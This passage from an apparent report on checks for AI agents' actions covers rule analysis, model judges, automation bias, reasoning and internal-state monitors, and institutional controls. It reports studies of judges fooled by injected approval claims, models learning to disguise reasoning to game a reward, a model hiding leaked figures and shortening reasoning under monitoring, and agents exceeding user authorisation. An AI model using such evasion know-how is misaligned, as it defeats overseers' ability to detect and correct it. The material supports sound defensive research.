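The hard part is deciding what to count together. An earlier version of the protocol combined an agent's requests across different tasks. Frequent harmless operations in one task raised the risk score in an unrelated, more valuable one, and the protocol refused requests it should have allowed. Fernandez fixed this by keeping a separate count for each combination of agent, type of action and resource. This narrower count has the same weakness as the cap per recipient, because someone can spread the activity over many counters. In a test where several agents sent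 requests to one shared resource, each agent got two approvals. Fernandez presents this as containment because the total grows only in proportion to the number of agents, but an attacker who could start 100 agents would still get 200 approvals.

Fernandez also tested an adversary who knew the scoring formula and kept every request within the policy. The share of requests that met any resistance fell to zero. A separate monitor detected the decline three batches of requests before the share reached zero. This is a useful warning, but an agent that had become better behaved would produce the same decline, so somebody would have to investigate before blocking anything.

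A record of past actions helps most when the company can describe the harmful pattern. Requiring someone other than the purchasing agent to confirm the delivery would stop the agent from paying its false supplier. This rule is a safety property, and to enforce it, the gate needs to record only who registered the supplier and who confirmed the delivery.

### Rules that no program can fully analyse

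As a company adds rules, it will want to check that they make sense together before using them. One basic check is whether a rule can ever block anything, since one that can't is probably a mistake. Ray proves that for some rule languages, no program can do this check correctly in every case.

If the language has two counters that rules can raise, lower and test for zero, its rules can imitate any computer program. Asking whether the rule will ever refuse an action then amounts to asking whether the program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide that. A company could create such rules unintentionally, for example by letting refunds restore a spending budget and returned goods restore a purchasing allowance. The gate can still apply these rules to one action at a time, but the company has no guarantee that software can check them in advance.

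Ray also identifies a more limited language for which the analysis always gives an answer. Its counters only go up, rules compare them only with fixed numbers, and the count for one recipient never affects the rule for another. These restrictions make the analysis possible. Once a total has passed its cap, the size of the excess doesn't matter, so the analyser can treat all larger totals alike. The rule applies to each recipient separately and in the same way, so the analyser can study one recipient in place of millions.

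The cap per recipient, the overall limit and the ban on sending after revocation all fit within this language. The daily cap doesn't need a counter that returns to zero, because each day gets a new counter. A rule that no freelancer may receive more than half of the day's total would not fit, since it compares two counters. The analysis is guaranteed to need only an amount of memory that grows moderately with the size of the rules (computer scientists call this class PSPACE), but it may take impractically long.

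### Agenra and the effects of changing a rule

*Agenra*, the system with a core written in Lean, addresses a problem that arises when a company revises its permissions. In its example, an agent may delete two objects, A and B, once each. The system searches a list of permissions in order and uses the first one that fits. The list contains a permission to delete B once, followed by a permission to delete A once.

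Someone now widens the permission for B so that it covers either object. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission, and the remaining one covers only A. The agent can then no longer delete B, although the revision only added to what it was allowed to do. It can also delete A twice, which nobody intended. Checking each request separately would miss both effects, because each deletion is still permitted on its own.

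*Agenra* therefore checks whether every sequence of calls that worked under the old permissions still works under the new ones. Software proposes how to match uses of the old permissions to uses of the new ones, and Lean verifies that the match holds after every possible call. The authors tested this on 51 revisions they wrote themselves. The system certified all 21 that preserved the old workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. They acknowledge that these revisions aren't representative of the changes companies make.

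A certified revision may still allow actions the operator doesn't want. In one test application, an agent can send the public part of a confidential report to a colleague at most once. Raising the limit to two preserves every old workflow, so the system certifies the change. The operator has to check separately whether the second send is acceptable.

For that purpose, *Agenra* can search all sequences of calls up to a chosen length. In the report application, a search of up to six steps visited 66,575 states in 0.8 seconds, and a search of up to eight steps visited more than 12 million in two and a half minutes. Because the number of states grows so quickly, the method suits only short tasks.

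The authors also attacked live agents with instructions to send the confidential report. Without protection, an agent based on the Qwen model sent it in 15 of 20 attempts, and one based on Hermes in 1 of 20. *Agenra* prevented all of these, as did a simpler guard handwritten for the task. Under attack, the Qwen agent finished its real work in only 5 of 20 attempts and the Hermes agent in only 10, with or without a guard. So the trials support using some check on outgoing messages, but they don't show that the verified core protects better than the simpler guard.

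### VIGIL and rules about a whole run

Agent developers increasingly package instructions, scripts and tools into reusable bundles called skills, whose documentation often contains rules in ordinary language. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns those rules into checks on an agent's whole run. The system records each tool call as an event, with its action, arguments, result and position in the run. A language model translates the rules into a formal language. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then checks the recorded events against each translated rule.

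In VIGIL's main example, an agent processes video from a car's dashboard camera to find moving objects. It estimates the camera's motion, uses that estimate to find the objects, and checks the format of the final output. The rules require it to validate the motion estimate before using it, but it never does. Each call looks normal and the output passes its format check, so the missing step is visible only in the history of calls. VIGIL's rule has to require that the agent validate the same estimate it uses, since validating some other file wouldn't help.

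Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, of which they had labelled 72 as violations.

| System | Violations found, out of 72 | False alarms, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec, which decides one action at a time | 34 | 12 |
| Progent, which lists permitted tool calls | 40 | 47 |
| A language model reading the whole run | 48 | 5 |

These results are good evidence that history matters for rules about the order of events and about what happened to a particular file. But the researchers kept a violation in the test only if they could identify it from the recorded events, which favours a system that works from those events. On AgentDojo, where a single action is usually enough to identify the violation, VIGIL and the language model performed almost equally well.

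In one of VIGIL's mistakes, the agent ran a script that created an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file. The rules required a check of the archive before the deletion, but VIGIL recorded only the call that started the script, not the steps inside it. In another, a rule restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the language model left out the word "bulk" when translating it, so VIGIL flagged the agent for moving a single appointment. The solver applies a rule consistently even if it is mistranslated. An operator could reduce the risk of translation errors by having someone review each translated rule and then reusing it.

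Rules in VIGIL's language can also require one event to follow another, such as a confirmation after a payment. The system can block an action that is forbidden or lacks a required earlier step. It checks for required later steps only when the run ends, so it could report a missing confirmation but not prevent the payment.

The researchers also applied VIGIL to 216 runs with skills published by companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks. It raised 44 alerts, 34 of which they confirmed as violations. In one run, the instructions required the agent to stop if the Databricks command-line software was missing or out of date. The agent's check did not show an acceptable version, but the agent continued. The researchers had replaced the outside software with stand-ins that only recorded the commands, so the study shows which calls VIGIL would have blocked but not how it would perform in live use.

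### Missing rules and questions of meaning

A gate can't enforce a rule that nobody has written. The original policy for sending Alice the report allowed any text labelled as public, even if it didn't come from the report. When *Agenra* replayed the calls from its trials, the verified core accepted five messages that the simple handwritten guard refused. The paper then added a rule that the text must come from the program that removes the confidential parts, and the core refused all five. An attacker could still feed other text through that program and have the agent send the result. Preventing this takes another rule, about what goes into the program.

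The proofs were still correct, because they concern whether the core enforces the policy it has. Testing and past incidents will reveal some omissions in the policy. A company can also refuse every action by default and permit specific ones, so that a forgotten case is more likely to block honest work than to release a bad payment. This doesn't help when the omission is in the permission itself, as it was with Alice's report.

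Other rules are easy to write but depend on a question that no fixed test settles. One of Ray's examples is a ban on emailing personal information to anyone who isn't on an approved list. The gate can look up the recipient and search the text for names and for numbers in the format of a bank card. But an email about "the manager who left the Lyon office after her operation" may identify someone without containing either. Ray's theorem covers such a rule only by assuming that something else correctly determines whether the email contains personal information.

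The company could replace the rule with one that a fixed test can check, such as a ban on text from the personnel database. That rule would block a harmless sentence copied from the database and miss a private detail that the agent had learned from an email. To keep the original rule, the company needs a person or a model to decide what counts as personal information, and the gate will enforce that decision even when it is wrong.

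## When a person or another model has to judge

Deciding whether an email identifies someone takes judgement, and any person or model that judges thousands of emails will flag some that identify no one and miss some that identify someone. A company can't avoid these mistakes, but it can influence which kind is more common by choosing the judge and what the judge may read.

### Misses and false blocks

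A model that acts as a judge usually scores each request on how suspicious it looks, and the check blocks requests that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets fewer bad requests through but blocks more good ones.

Suppose a large company's agents propose 10,000 consequential actions a day, of which 10 are inadmissible. A judge with a miss rate of 10 per cent and a false-block rate of 2 per cent stops 9 of the 10 bad actions, along with about 200 of the 9,990 good ones. Only 9 of its roughly 209 daily alarms, or about 4 per cent, are real. The judge assesses about 98 per cent of all actions correctly, but most of its alarms are false because good actions are so much more common than bad ones.

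If an employee spends three minutes on each alarm, reviewing the alarms takes more than ten hours a day. Suppose a lower threshold would halve the miss rate to 5 per cent but triple the false-block rate to 6 per cent. Every two days, the company would catch one more bad action but have to review about 800 more false alarms, which would take 40 hours. The extra work is worthwhile if the bad action is a payment of 48,000 euros to a criminal, but not if it is the deletion of a draft. The company should therefore set different thresholds for different kinds of action.

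A low miss rate is also less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. According to Ray, if a judge's mistakes are independent and its miss rate is β, at least one of *H* attempts gets through with probability 1 − (1 − β)^*H*. With a miss rate of 10 per cent and five attempts, that is 41 per cent.

### How carefully people approve

The obvious judge is a person who approves or rejects each request. But people who supervise machines are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it properly. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on designing approvals for agents, cites a 2010 research review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who found the bias in experts as well as beginners.

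Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask users for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests. That rate alone doesn't show that they are careless, since a perfect reviewer in the example above would approve 99.9 per cent.

An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of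 those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

Real users might do better than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The comparison covers only misses, so it doesn't show how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. Still, the gap is so large that these reservations probably don't reverse it for routine requests. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

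Part of the problem is what people are asked to approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. These reports can't show how often approval fails, since people rarely report its successes.

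Asking for more approvals can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The second guard's routine requests use up the attention that the reviewer needs for the dangerous one, even though sending more requests seems more cautious. The paper treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource, which the company should use where it is most likely to change a decision.

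Some agent platforms already limit which actions need a person's approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of its plans, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. They may reject plans for reasons of taste, but the difference suggests that people engage with a proposal they can understand. The final request still needs to be checked after a plan is approved.

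An attacker can also exploit the approver directly. The *Singapore Consensus* cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or to present harmless-looking summaries that they will accept. An agent's own justification creates a similar risk, because a fraudster who has deceived the agent can benefit from its persuasive case for the request. However, a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce people's overreliance on AI when they make its answer easier to check. The finance officer should therefore see the amount, the new account and the supplier's confirmation first. The agent's justification is useful mainly if it points to a record that she can open herself.

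### What EU law requires of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and credit assessment. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

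These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force six days earlier postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives it as 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

An accounts-payable agent would probably not count as high-risk, but a bank's agent that decides on personal loans probably would. Article 14 sets no maximum miss rate. A developer could give reviewers clear information, a stop button and a warning about automation bias, and they could still approve most of the bad requests. To find out whether its oversight works, a bank would have to test the reviewers, for example by occasionally planting a bad request among the real ones.

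### A model in place of the approver

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is one of the better documented model judges. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that read-only operations and edits to project files go ahead without it. The classifier judges other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no filter that errs towards blocking. If the filter blocks an action, the model considers the same request again and reasons before deciding.

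Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and misses on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The table applies those rates to the example of 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them inadmissible.

| Version of the judge | False-block rate | Miss rate | False alarms a day | Bad actions missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | About 849 | 0.7 |
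| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | About 40 | 1.7 |

The second stage removes about 800 false alarms and lets through one more bad action a day. The 17 per cent is uncertain because it is based on 52 cases, about nine of which were misses. The true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent, by a standard statistical calculation.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change had not agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. A classifier could similarly misread an instruction to pay what the company owes a supplier as permission to pay an invoice that the company disputes.

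Later tests gave quite different miss rates. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12 per cent of them at first, and 7 per cent after Anthropic gave it more information about the systems it was protecting. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside stress test in which the classifier missed 81 per cent of the risky actions in 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Part of this failure lies in what the system sends to the classifier, because many of the risky changes were file edits that never reached it.

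A miss rate describes a judge on a particular set of cases, and a company needs many of its own bad cases to estimate it. Ray tested 23 model judges on 132 instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark, 35 of which were attacks. He then used a statistical method to choose blocking thresholds that would keep the expected miss rate below a set limit. For a limit of 5 per cent, every judge had to block everything, mostly because the sample was small. Each threshold was based on only 17 or 18 attacks, and the method needs at least 19 to support a 5 per cent limit, even for a judge that has made no mistakes. At a limit of 10 per cent, one of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, still blocked 78 per cent of the harmless instructions.

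### What to show the judge

A judge that sees only an action often can't tell whether it was authorised. Ray presented each of 123 tool calls twice, with identical wording for the call and the instruction behind it. The instruction came from the user in one version and from a tool's output, where an attacker might have planted it, in the other. A judge that sees only the call can do no better than guess which version is unauthorised. When told where the instruction came from, a model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as more suspicious 97 per cent of the time. Smaller models benefited much less from this information. One with 3 billion parameters managed 56 per cent, and the smallest did no better than chance.

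Anthropic compared three versions of its classifier. The version given only the agent's tool calls had the lowest miss rate, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Adding the users' messages largely solved this. When Anthropic also added the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls, the classifier did worse on cases where the agent had overstepped. Anthropic therefore removes both, partly so that the agent's messages can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision and partly to keep out hostile instructions in material the agent has read.

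Model judges can be persuaded by the text they review. Ray added a short statement to that text claiming that an administrator had already approved the request, and left the harmful instructions unchanged. With the threshold fixed, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges he tested this way. An approval should therefore reach the judge as a signed record that software has verified, never as a sentence in the material under review.

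Outside records are usually the safest information to add to what a judge sees. Anthropic's classifier is now given information about whether code is about to go to a public or private destination, and whether a command would discard unsaved work. These facts come from the systems that the action affects.

### The best judge never loses by knowing more

Anthropic's classifier got worse when it could read more, which seems to conflict with a theorem in Ray's paper. Let *S* be everything a judge can read before deciding, and let β be the highest miss rate the company will accept. Among all the decision rules that use only *S* and miss at most β of the bad requests, call the lowest possible false-block rate *roc_S*(β). Now suppose a second judge can read *S′*, which includes everything in *S* and possibly more. Then, for every β,

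*roc_S′*(β) ≤ *roc_S*(β).

The second judge's best rule can't be worse than the first's, because the second judge can always ignore the extra material and decide exactly as the first would. The best rule comes from classical statistics. For each request, the judge divides the probability of seeing the evidence if the request were bad by the probability of seeing it if the request were good, and blocks the request when the ratio is high enough.

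The extra material may not help. If the supplier's bank has already confirmed who owns the account, the agent's statement that it trusts the account probably adds nothing.

The theorem depends on two conditions that real systems often break. First, it assumes that the judge applies the best possible rule for the information available, but a company's judge may use that information badly. Second, it covers one decision at a time and assumes that the check doesn't influence the requests or evidence the judge receives.

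Anthropic's result is an example of the first problem. The extra text could not have harmed an ideal judge, but it harmed the one Anthropic had. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, analyse this gap for judges that read an agent's reasoning. They compare an ideal judge that reads both the prompt and the reasoning with one that reads only the prompt. The gain in accuracy, δ, has limits:

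0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*)).

Here *X* is the prompt, *Z* is the reasoning and *Y* is the fact the judge has to determine, such as whether the output cheats on a test. The mutual information *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) measures how much the reasoning reveals about *Y* beyond what the prompt does. If it is zero, there is no gain, and if it is 0.02 in natural units, the gain can't exceed 20 percentage points.

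An agent's reasoning can shape an action without helping a judge evaluate it. For example, an agent may work out which of two invoices to pay first. Reading that reasoning helps predict the agent's next request, but it may contain nothing about whether either invoice is fraudulent.

Anwar and colleagues describe two ways real judges fall short of the ideal. A judge has an *information gap* if it can't tell from the reasoning what the agent will do. It has an *elicitation error* if it would misjudge the agent's output even when shown that output. For example, it might correctly predict which payment the agent is about to make but not recognise it as fraud. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models. A company could remove the information gap by using the agent's own model as the judge, but the judge and the agent might then make the same mistakes.

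### When the agent reacts to the check

The second condition fails when the agent responds to being blocked. Suppose one agent stops after the check refuses a bad payment, while another submits a different bad payment. With the check switched off, the two agents behave identically and the judge gives them identical scores. Ray uses a pair like this to prove that no analysis of the judge's scores and runs without the check can always establish how well the check will work in use, so someone has to switch it on and observe what happens.

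He did this with a small agent on AgentDojo tasks, using 949 runs for each condition.

| Condition | Share of calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | None | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| Lighter judge | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| Stricter judge | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

The stricter judge prevented most attacks but also blocked most of the agent's calls. The lighter judge disrupted the agent little, but its effect on attacks was not statistically significant. Ray then ran 389 tasks both with and without a check. The lighter judge stopped 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only when it was on. The stricter judge stopped 34, and 5 others succeeded only when it was on. Ray takes the new attacks as proof that blocking changes what the agent does next. Some may be due to chance, since an agent can behave differently on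 two attempts at the same task, but this is a good reason not to estimate a check's benefit from recorded runs alone.

Anthropic's system deliberately lets a blocked agent continue. It tells the agent why the action was refused and instructs it to find a safer route without trying to get around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user. Letting the agent continue means a false block does much less harm, because the agent can usually finish the task another way. It also gives a compromised agent several chances to learn what the judge will accept.

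An agent may also change because a person or another model reads its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues trained a model on difficult mathematics problems, with the scoring deliberately flawed so that any negative number counted as correct. A second model read the reasoning for signs of cheating, and the first earned a higher reward if the second found none. The first model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give a negative answer. The researchers reduced this behaviour by adding a reward for reasoning that helps to predict the answer. They also found that reasoning can become misleading without any training pressure on it.

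The danger is that the reasoning becomes worthless without anyone noticing, and the judge goes on trusting it. If the judge knew, it could ignore the reasoning and do no worse than before. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) offers an explanation of why reasoning is useful in some settings and unreliable in others. Training rewards a model for solving its task, so its reasoning need not preserve details that matter only to someone monitoring it.

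### How much reasoning text helps

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published tests that measure how much an agent's reasoning helps a judge. One model performs a task, and a second model, the judge, answers a question about what the first did. In some tests, the researchers add a hint and ask the judge whether it influenced the first model's answer. In others, the judge has to identify the steps the first model took, or predict a property of its output, such as whether its code cheats.

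The researchers let the judge read the reasoning alone, the actions and outputs alone, or everything. Their score combines the share of real cases the judge detects with the share of innocent cases it correctly clears, so a judge can't do well by flagging everything. Guan and colleagues found that judges that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those limited to actions, and that longer reasoning generally helped. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the same pattern in its more recent tests. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) finds a similar gap in models that run the same layers repeatedly. In some of its examples, the reasoning openly stated the link to a hint, but the final answer left that link out.

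These results don't transfer directly to a payment check. They concern the model's reasons for an answer, such as whether a hint influenced it, and those reasons don't determine whether a company owes 48,000 euros. OpenAI's tests similarly indicate that many highly destructive actions would look incriminating enough without the model's reasoning. OpenAI considers the reasoning more important for detecting subtle misbehaviour, such as deliberately doing poor safety research, which looks the same from the outside as an honest failure.

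The value of reasoning text can change quickly from one model to the next. At most lengths of reasoning, judges that read only the reasoning did worse on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This was mainly because Astra wrote less, sometimes nothing at all, and often left out the evidence the judge needed. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but it remained in two of the tests because a change the researchers had made shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave an explanation that seemed independent of that change. Judges that could read everything also generally did worse on Astra.

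Judges that saw only actions did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the difference was a real improvement, since Astra's final answers more often mentioned the hint that had influenced them. But in one test, both models secretly passed on confidential figures, and Astra usually hid them in conspicuous blocks of code while GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler methods. OpenAI concludes that Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding the violation, not because it was less intent on hiding it.

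OpenAI also found that Astra controls the content and style of its reasoning much better than earlier models when instructed to. In one test, it shortened its reasoning disproportionately when told only that a monitor was reading. When OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, judges that saw its actions detected sabotage much better than those that saw only its reasoning. These are artificial conditions, and OpenAI reports that Astra respects security restrictions better than its predecessor overall. But The Stack reported that Tomek Korbak, a researcher at the company, wrote on social media that he was "deeply worried" by the trend because nothing yet replaces this kind of monitoring well.

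### How much internal states help

If models write down less of their reasoning, a judge could use their internal computation. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an experiment that gave Qwen3.6-27B a second role, the *observer*, which answers questions about what the ordinary assistant did or would do. The observer shares the assistant's weights and can draw on the internal activity that produced the assistant's answer. The assistant never sees the observer's questions or replies.

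To train the observer, the researchers asked it to predict the assistant's behaviour and compared its predictions with samples of what the assistant did. They also gave the assistant hidden instructions, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, and trained the observer to describe the resulting behaviour without seeing those instructions. A separate procedure kept the assistant's behaviour close to the original.

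They then tested the observer on five kinds of behaviour it had not been trained to detect, including flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. The score is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect judge would score 1.

| Judge | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Observer sharing the assistant's weights | 0.907 |
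| Assistant trained to be more honest | 0.864 |
| Outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Model trained to describe the assistant's internal activity | 0.796 |
| Assistant answering a follow-up question | 0.776 |

Access to the model's internals probably accounts for part of the observer's advantage. Two larger models trained on the same questions and answers, but without the assistant's weights, scored only 0.684 and 0.647. But access alone isn't enough, because the model trained to describe internal activity did worse than an outside model that read the transcript.

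The observer's advantage also disappeared when the judges reasoned before answering. The observer then scored 0.823, and a much larger outside model reading the transcript scored 0.822. The researchers suspect that asking for a single stated probability gave a coarser score than reading the model's preferences between answers directly.

The experiment covers one fairly small model, and the test for cheating on coding tasks has only 40 cases. The assistant wrote no reasoning in the transcripts, so the experiment can't show whether the observer beats a judge that reads reasoning. The scores also don't give the miss rate at a false-block rate a company could tolerate. If only one request in 1,000 is bad, a judge with a score of 0.907 might still raise far too many false alarms. Ray therefore recommends reporting both error rates at the threshold a company would use.

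Training the observer also made the assistant easier for the other judges to assess. The retrained assistant's answers to follow-up questions scored 0.892, up from 0.776, though the researchers don't know why. Because the two roles are linked, a misaligned assistant could also corrupt the observer. For this reason, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* advises against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, which might learn to evade the observer.

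### A signal that can trigger review but never grant permission

Tatsat and Shater proposed using scores from a model's internal activity to allow an action, send it to review or block it. A more cautious design would not use the scores to allow actions. The outside check decides first, using the exact request, the attestations and the rules. If it refuses the action, the refusal stands. If it would release the action, the system then looks at the internal signal, which might come from a probe, an observer or a model that reads the reasoning. The system holds the action for review if the signal is high and otherwise lets it go ahead based on the outside evidence alone.

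The signal can then block actions that the outside check would release, but it can't release any that the check would block. For any fixed sequence of requests, it therefore can't increase the number of misses, however bad it is. A model can't get extra actions approved by writing harmless-looking reasoning or none at all. The drawbacks are extra delay and more false blocks.

In the example of 10,000 actions a day, the outside check releases about 9,790 good actions and 1 bad one. Suppose the internal signal flags half of the bad actions that reach it and 1 per cent of the good ones. It would send about 98 actions a day to review, and the company would stop a bad one about every two days if the reviewers always recognised it. If they were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who rejected 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, it would stop one only about every 15 days. Much of the benefit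 therefore depends on giving reviewers few enough cases, and good enough records, to judge each one properly.

The reviewer should see the request and the outside records before learning why the signal was high, since the agent's reasoning might otherwise persuade her. The company should also review a random sample of requests with a low signal, because otherwise it can't tell how many bad ones the signal misses. It should repeat this whenever the model changes.

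Anthropic describes blocking actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary, since a model may hide its intentions but still propose a forbidden action, or reveal a bad intention and then propose an action that looks innocent. OpenAI's internal monitor can page a person who can stop Astra's work, which is useful during a long research task. But a payment has to wait for the reviewer's answer, because the money may be gone before anyone responds to a page.

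## Which institutions can own the check

In the accounts-payable example, the reviewer who holds a suspicious payment works for the company, so a manager in a hurry can overrule her or remove the check. The company's bank could also refuse the payment, and an auditor, a public authority or the people who attest the facts could stop it in other ways. These institutions differ in what they can stop, how quickly they can act and whether the operator can get rid of them.

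### Five possible owners

| Owner | What it can veto | Speed | Whose rules | Who pays | Can the operator switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's own control department | Any action that passes through the operator's systems | Milliseconds for a fixed rule, minutes or hours for a person | The operator's | The operator | Yes |
| Counterparty or resource owner, such as a bank or card network | Any use of its own accounts or systems | Usually seconds | Its contract terms, within the law | Its customers, through fees | No, but the operator can move to a competitor |
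| Independent attester or licensing body | Actions for which somebody demands its attestation | Seconds to look up a register, days for a new inquiry | Its own, or a statute | Applicants, members or taxpayers | Only if the operator set the requirement itself |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | A certificate or a favourable report, rarely a single action | Weeks or months | A published standard or a contract | Usually the organisation under review | Often, by ending the contract |
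| Public authority | A licence, a product or a whole activity, occasionally a single action | Usually months | A statute | Taxpayers or licence holders | No, but it can appeal |

The control department has the most information, and it can add a rule the same afternoon. But it reports to managers who want suppliers paid on time, and nobody outside the company would notice if those managers suspended the check during a busy week.

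A bank can refuse a payment even if those managers want it to go through. *Response to Consultation*, Erik P's submission to an international financial body, uses the example of a cash machine. Someone with a Citibank card can withdraw 200 dollars from a Bank of America machine on a Saturday, although the banks won't settle until Monday. Before the machine pays out, separate authorities each verify one condition: the customer's identity, the state of the account, the relationship between the banks, or compliance with regulations.

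A card network could give an AI agent a card number that works only with named merchants and up to a set amount. The network would refuse any other purchase on that card, even if the agent had found a way around the company's gateway. But the network would have a commercial reason to limit false blocks, since it earns no fee on a refused payment.

An attester, such as a body that licenses prescribers, has a veto only if someone requires its attestation. If a hospital's own policy requires prescribers to hold a valid registration, the hospital can remove the veto by deleting the policy. It cannot do that when the law forbids the pharmacy to dispense the drug unless the prescriber has one, even though the licensing body does the same work in both cases.

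Auditors normally arrive after thousands of payments have gone out. They can find a gap in the check and refuse to certify it, but they can't hold a payment before it goes out. The company also usually chooses and pays its auditor, which creates a conflict of interest.

Public authorities sometimes decide on single actions, as air traffic controllers do, but no government could review 400 payments a day from every company. A more practical approach is for the authority to make a private firm run the check and punish the firm if it doesn't. The United States adopted a rule of this kind for stock trading in 2010, and one firm's failure to follow it is publicly documented in unusual detail.

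### The market access rule

An order can reach an American stock exchange only under the identifier of a broker with access to that exchange. By 2010, some brokers were letting customers such as hedge funds send orders under the broker's identifier without going through the broker's systems. In some cases nobody checked the orders, an arrangement traders called "naked" access. The broker was legally responsible for the trades but might not know about them.

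The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this practice with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which adopted the rule, gives an example of the risk. Trading programs could place more than 1,000 orders a second, so one that malfunctioned unnoticed for two minutes could place 120,000 orders. At 300 shares an order and 20 dollars a share, these would be worth 720 million dollars.

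The rule requires brokers to check orders before they reach the exchange. The checks must be reasonably designed to block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, orders that appear to be mistakes, and orders that the customer isn't allowed to place. The broker must review its checks at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

The checks must also be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a hedge fund can't raise its own limit. The broker may use another company's software, but the SEC expects that company to be independent of the broker's customers. The broker may also hand some regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final investor better. But the first broker remains responsible for those checks and must keep reviewing them itself, because it can't rely only on the other broker's attestation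 that suitable controls exist.

A company that buys an AI agent with a built-in payment check is in a similar position. The supplier's word that the check works is the kind of assurance the SEC told brokers not to rely on.

Some brokers objected that every firm in a chain would have to repeat the same checks, which would slow trading. The SEC replied that the rule requires only one layer of checks, run by the broker with access to the exchange. A hedge fund's orders therefore go through a check owned by a broker that the fund can't overrule. But the rule also covers orders that a broker's own software generates. In that case the broker both operates the software and owns the check, as Knight Capital did.

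### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its SMARS order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how SMARS failed on 1 August 2012. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

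SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to stop sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that was supposed to replace Power Peg and that reused the setting that had once switched it on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and Knight had no procedure for a colleague to check the work.

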